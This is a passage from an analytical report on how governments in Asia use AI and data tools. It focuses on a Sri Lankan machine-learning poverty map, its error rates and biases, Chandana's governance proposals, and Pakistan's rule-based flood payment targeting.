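Governments in the region are adopting AI much faster than anyone is recording what it does. Many already use it for routine administration and to process applications, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *AI for the next generation of public services* (2025). In December 2025, Chandana made a similar point about Sri Lanka's whole economy, including health care, rather than government alone. Perera reported for LIRNEasia that Chandana told a newspaper it was wrong to think the country hadn't widely adopted AI, and that its use was less visible there.

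Evidence of what these systems achieve is much thinner. Aneja, Gupta and John, in *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, a 2025 chapter for UNDP, found few documented examples in Asia and the Pacific with evidence over time. Most came from Singapore, South Korea and well-funded local governments in China. They describe their own chapter as partial and speculative for this reason. (Gupta also co-wrote the India case in Chandana's regional study, so the two projects share some expertise and perhaps some blind spots.)

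Their examples include Traffy Fondue, a platform that lets Bangkok residents report problems such as broken streetlights or piles of rubbish. The city received almost 600,000 complaints through it within two years. Another is an AI system in Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, that sends complaints to the responsible department, sets deadlines and alerts senior officials when many people report the same problem. The complaint count shows that people in Bangkok use the platform. To judge whether it improves the city, one would also want to know how quickly workers made repairs before and after it was introduced, and whether poorer districts waited longer. Neither system decides who gets welfare payments, where mistakes would usually do more harm.

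Kyrgyzstan outranks Singapore in GIRAI, while much of the evidence in the UNDP chapter comes from Singapore. These results don't conflict because the two sources measure different things, and a country can have better rules on paper but fewer systems that have been studied. Neither source can show whether a particular agency's decisions are accurate or fair.

An inventory of government algorithms would help with that by listing each system, the agency that runs it, what it decides and ideally how often it is wrong. Such lists are no longer unusual. The OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) mapped 83 repositories of public algorithms around the world and compared what they disclose about automated and partly automated decisions.

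The closest thing in LIRNEasia's work is the Asia AI4D Observatory, a three-year project it leads with the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia. The project began in February 2026 with Canadian and British public funding. LIRNEasia (2026) plans to compare countries' progress, review existing AI indexes and build a regional repository of responsible AI use cases. The repository would be useful, but because it is meant for responsible uses, it is likely to leave out the systems that most need scrutiny. *Asia AI4D Observatory*, the project description from the Canadian funder IDRC, also emphasises health, education, agriculture and climate resilience and does not mention welfare or policing.

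In the first year, the observatory's partners also intend to develop a framework for evaluating AI projects. If they required each entry in the repository to include error rates for different groups and the number of successful appeals, it could begin to supply the evidence that Aneja and colleagues found scarce.

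## What building data tools for public agencies shows about data quality and bias

Chandana's team has measured error rates for its own model, a map that ranks small areas of Sri Lanka by poverty. An agency could use such a map to decide where to send aid or surveyors when the last census is years old. Other LIRNEasia researchers had already worked on the idea. *Predicting population-level socio-economic characteristics using Call Detail Records (CDRs) in Sri Lanka* (Fernando, Surendra and colleagues, 2018) examined what could be learned about whole populations from phone records. *Using mobile call detail records (CDRs) and remote sensing data* (Algama and Chandana, 2023) then presented a first draft of the poverty map. Viren Dias, who played a key part in building the map's poverty index, and Kasun Amarasinghe of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote the later versions with them.

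### How the poverty map works

The map covers 13,985 Grama Niladhari (GN) divisions, the country's smallest administrative areas. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used three kinds of data from 2013:

- **Phone records:** how often and how long people called, how far they travelled and what type of handset they had, from the call detail records of two leading operators.
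- **Maps and satellite measurements:** night-time lights, vegetation, rainfall, distance to roads, population, births and ethnic groups, among others.
- **Satellite images:** a neural network turned the image of each division into 128 numbers.

Phone tower coverage doesn't match administrative boundaries, so the team divided the map into areas by nearest tower. They then gave each GN division the average, total or most common value of the tower areas that overlapped it. Rural towers are far apart, so a poor village and its richer neighbour can end up with nearly the same phone data.

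The team also needed a measure of poverty as ground truth. No public data existed for areas this small, so they built an index from the 2012 census, starting with 109 variables on matters such as housing, sanitation and possessions. They combined these using principal component analysis, which finds the weighting that captures the most variation between places. The index reflects what households own and how they live, rather than what they spend.

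Algama and Chandana first tried unsupervised models, which are trained without the census index. They ran principal component analysis on the phone and satellite data and treated the main component as a measure of poverty. With satellite and map data alone, this measure identified 45 per cent of the poorest quarter of GN divisions, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking divisions at random. It identified 6.1 per cent with phone records alone and 3.3 per cent with all the data combined.

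Algama and Chandana concluded that the two models with phone data performed very poorly. When they looked for the poorest half of the country, the combined model found only 26 per cent of it, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A score that low suggests that the ranking was backwards, since the method doesn't determine which end of a component is the poor one. Reversing the ranking would have found 74 per cent, slightly more than the 71 per cent from satellite and map data. The phone records may therefore have been more informative than they looked, though some ground truth is needed to tell which end of the ranking is poor.

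Supervised models avoid this problem by learning from the census index. In the 2026 study, the team labelled the 1,925 divisions below a fixed index score as poor. They trained a random forest, which combines the results of 1,000 decision trees, to estimate the probability that each division had that label. They then sorted the divisions by this probability to produce the map.

### How accurate it is

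Algama and colleagues judged the map by how well it would identify the poorest GN divisions if an agency had money for only a quarter of them, or about 3,500. The random forest picked out 83 per cent of the poorest quarter, compared with 45 per cent for choosing the divisions that are darkest at night. Nationally, the random forest would find about 2,900 of the 3,500 poorest divisions, and the money for the other 600 would go to divisions that were better off.

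The map is less reliable when the budget is small. The table shows how many of the poorest GN divisions and divisional secretariat (DS) divisions the random forest found. The 331 DS divisions are the next level up from GN divisions.

| Data used | 25 poorest DS divisions | 100 poorest GN divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, map and satellite data, with images | 86% | 55% |
| Map and satellite measurements only | 69% | 44% |
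| Phone records only | 67% | 34% |

The phone records can't take all the credit for the combined model's lead, because it was also the only one to use the images.

*Informing Public Policy with Machine Learning* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that the models had correctly identified 22 of the 25 poorest DS divisions, judged against census and household survey measures. The 2026 version drops this stronger claim and explains that its similar score of 86 per cent measures only agreement with the team's census index.

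This matters because the index is a rough guide to poverty. Only 17 of its 25 poorest DS divisions are also among the 25 poorest in the official estimates of consumption poverty, which the World Bank and Sri Lanka's statistics department made from the census and a household survey. If a map found 22 of the index's 25, it could have found anywhere from 14 to 20 of the official 25.

Accuracy also depends on where one tests the map. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so a division is easier to predict when the training data include the one next door. The random forest identified 87 per cent of the poorest quarter when the team split GN divisions at random between training and testing, but 83 per cent when they kept all the GN divisions in a DS division together. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the team couldn't establish whether the neural network had learned from the census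 scores of the test areas.

They then held back one province at a time. A model trained on the other eight found 94 per cent of the poorest quarter in Western Province, but only 46 per cent in Northern Province, which the civil war had badly affected. This test is harsher than an agency would face with data from every province, but it is realistic where surveyors can't reach a region, which is where a government would most want a substitute for a survey.

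### Where the bias comes from

The biggest bias may come from the definition of poverty. All 1,925 divisions that the team labelled poor were rural, so the models had no examples of poor urban divisions to learn from. The models also ranked places less accurately within towns, where the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.52, compared with 0.76 in the countryside (1 would be a perfect match). This is a serious weakness for current use because LIRNEasia's own survey found that urban poverty had tripled by 2023.

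Phone records might help find the poorest areas in towns, but Algama and colleagues no longer regard their advantage over satellite and map data as established. In the 2025 version, a random forest using only phone records found 83 per cent of the 100 poorest urban divisions, against 61 per cent for satellite and map data.

Phone records also leave out people without phones, combine the activity of people who share one, and can underrepresent customers of other operators. If the poorest families in a village have no phone, the records cover only their better-off neighbours, and the village may look richer than it is. Averaging the records over a wider area doesn't correct for the missing families.

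The data are also old. In 2025 the team wrote that they had intentionally overfitted the models to the census because they had no independent data for testing. They assumed that the link between poverty and the phone and satellite data would stay stable, so that the models could fill in the years between censuses. This is a strong assumption for phones, since owning a smartphone in 2013 was probably a better indicator of income than it is now. The 2026 version is more cautious and states that its results don't establish how well the map would work today.

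Places unlike their surroundings are harder to estimate accurately. The team compared each GN division with its eight nearest neighbours and found that errors were 10.8 per cent larger in the third of divisions that stood out most than in the third that stood out least. The overall relationship was weak, and the divisions that stood out most included rich enclaves as well as poor ones. Still, a smooth map could mislead where a slum sits beside a wealthy suburb. Adding data on how each division differed from its neighbours barely improved the estimates.

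An auditor may need data on ethnicity to check for discrimination, but this model used ethnicity as an input. That could lead an agency to rate two otherwise identical villages differently because of who lives there. Algama and colleagues accept that this use needs a clear justification and an audit for discriminatory effects.

### Why an area score can't decide a household's case

Even a perfect map would be a bad way to choose which families to pay. In an invented example, two GN divisions have 400 households each, with 240 poor households in the first and 60 in the second. The map correctly ranks the first as poorer, so the government pays everyone there, including 160 households that aren't poor, and gives nothing to the 60 poor households in the second. A map's score of 83 per cent is also not the chance that a family in a selected area is poor, which is 60 per cent in this example.

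Algama and colleagues say much the same: nobody should treat area scores as household labels, and a low poverty score shouldn't by itself exclude anyone from support. They suggest using the rankings to plan survey visits or outreach, after checking the map against current data. Officials would then decide with recent household evidence, local consultation and a way to appeal. This seems like the right role for the map, because a wrong ranking would waste a surveyor's trip rather than a family's payment. (It could still cost a family its payment if surveyors never visited the places the map missed, which is why the team wants outreach there too.)

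They describe this only as a possible application and haven't evaluated it, so the study doesn't show whether using such a map would get more money to poor families. It does show that the map can be built and where it tends to be wrong.

Privacy is another obstacle. People can sometimes be re-identified from phone records even after names are removed, and an operator's permission to use the records doesn't mean its subscribers consented. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it doesn't document the original consent or ethics review. In 2025 the team advised others to start with satellite data because legal and technical requirements made phone records hard to use. The table above suggests that this could reduce accuracy considerably.

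### Contact tracing, electricity and ambulances

*Key considerations and recommendations for public health officials* (Chandana and Bandaranayake, 2020), written during the pandemic, gives advice on wearable devices that record who has been near whom. (This is Ramathi Bandaranayake, not Sukitha Bandaranayake, who worked on the regional AI study.) Wearables could reach people who can't use phone apps because they have no smartphone, as LIRNEasia's *Is wearable technology the future of contact tracing?* points out, but governments would have to produce them cheaply and win the public's trust.

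Chandana and Bandaranayake (2021) recommended an expert working group, gradual deployment with continuous monitoring, voluntary use by default, public education and independent oversight. There is no public evidence that a health agency adopted the advice.

The team's household electricity dataset is more directly relevant to welfare. Chandana told a LIRNEasia forum that poorer households were spending more because they relied on inefficient appliances, according to Daily FT's *Data, AI, and Sri Lanka’s future* (2024). Electricity use may therefore be a less reliable sign of wealth, since an old refrigerator could push a poor family over the limit in Aswesuma's scoring.

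Sri Lanka's state ambulance service, 1990 Suwa Seriya, is also exploring AI. The World Bank's *Innovating for better health, saving lives* describes research on how to integrate AI into the emergency response system, rather than a system in use. It presents the research as the service's own work, and there is no public evidence that Chandana's team built an ambulance tool.

### Chandana's advice to governments

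At the AI Asia Summit in Colombo in November 2024, Chandana argued that the public sector should adopt AI strategically and in phases. LIRNEasia's *Adopting AI in Sri Lanka's public sector* (2024) reports that he discussed several government pilots. According to LIRNEasia's *AI adoption Archives*, such projects often began with good data and with decision-makers who knew their field and had the power to act.

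He made more specific proposals a year later in an interview with Munasinghe (2025), *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance*. He proposed public registries of the AI systems that government uses, including the data involved and the groups affected. He also said people should be told which data and factors mattered in a decision about them, and how to challenge it. He favoured independent audits with published summaries, and training for judges, regulators and frontline officials. He preferred to start with existing laws and non-binding guidance because Sri Lanka lacks the capacity to enforce a comprehensive AI law.

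This is sensible, but it relies heavily on laws that are weaker than Chandana made them sound. He told Munasinghe that the PDPA lets people request a review of solely automated decisions with "significant effects". Section 18 sets a much stricter test, and nobody can request a review under it yet. Without binding rules, an agency could also leave its most questionable system off the registry.

### Testing the advice against Pakistan's flood payments

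Pakistan is a useful test because its government had much of what Chandana recommends. After the 2022 floods, the Benazir Income Support Programme (BISP) made one-off payments of 25,000 rupees, about $90, to some 2.7 million families. In *Data, algorithmic targeting, and artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, Kemal (2026) used documents and 15 interviews with officials and provincial political actors to study how BISP chose the families.

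The system used fixed rules rather than machine learning. Disaster authorities listed the flooded areas, and BISP looked up households there in a national registry that covers about 87 per cent of the population. BISP kept those with a poverty score below a cut-off, generally 32. The national identity agency, NADRA, then applied BISP's filters using other government databases, removing people who had a passport, a new vehicle, a government job or pension, or a phone bill above 1,000 rupees a month.

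BISP's registry was extensive, but it recorded how poor a family was in normal times, not whether it had lost its house or animals in the flood. A family just above the cut-off could lose both and receive no payment. About 96 per cent of the families paid were already receiving regular BISP payments. Data are sound only if they suit the particular decision, and even a large, well-kept registry may not.

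BISP couldn't find some of the flooded areas in its registry because the disaster authorities spelled place names differently. Elderly women sometimes couldn't collect their money because their fingerprints had become too faint to match.

NADRA staff understood why the filters could reject the wrong people. They told Kemal that some poor people get passports for a pilgrimage paid for with life savings or loans, and that several relatives may share one phone. But BISP had designed the filters, so the staff's expertise wasn't enough to prevent these problems. Chandana's point about giving decision-makers power therefore matters as much as his point about expertise.

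The case also supports his call for explanations. Applicants didn't always know how BISP had judged them, and one official said that technology couldn't rationally explain to people why they were excluded. That is a poor excuse for a system like this, because a text message could have told a family that it was rejected because of a passport and how to object.

Kemal recommends adding AI, with human oversight, to widen coverage and catch errors, and argues that its benefits outweigh the risks of delayed assessments. But the study didn't test any AI system, and a more advanced model trained on the same poverty scores would still miss flood damage. The study also included no interviews with recipients or rejected families, so it identifies ways the system could exclude people without showing how many it excluded or what happened to them.

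Punjab's provincial government instead sent people to survey the damage house by house, recording each home's location and giving it a QR code. This is closer to how Algama and colleagues propose using their map, with a visit before the decision. A house-by-house survey is probably slower, and Kemal doesn't report how many damaged homes each method missed, which an agency would need to know to choose between them.
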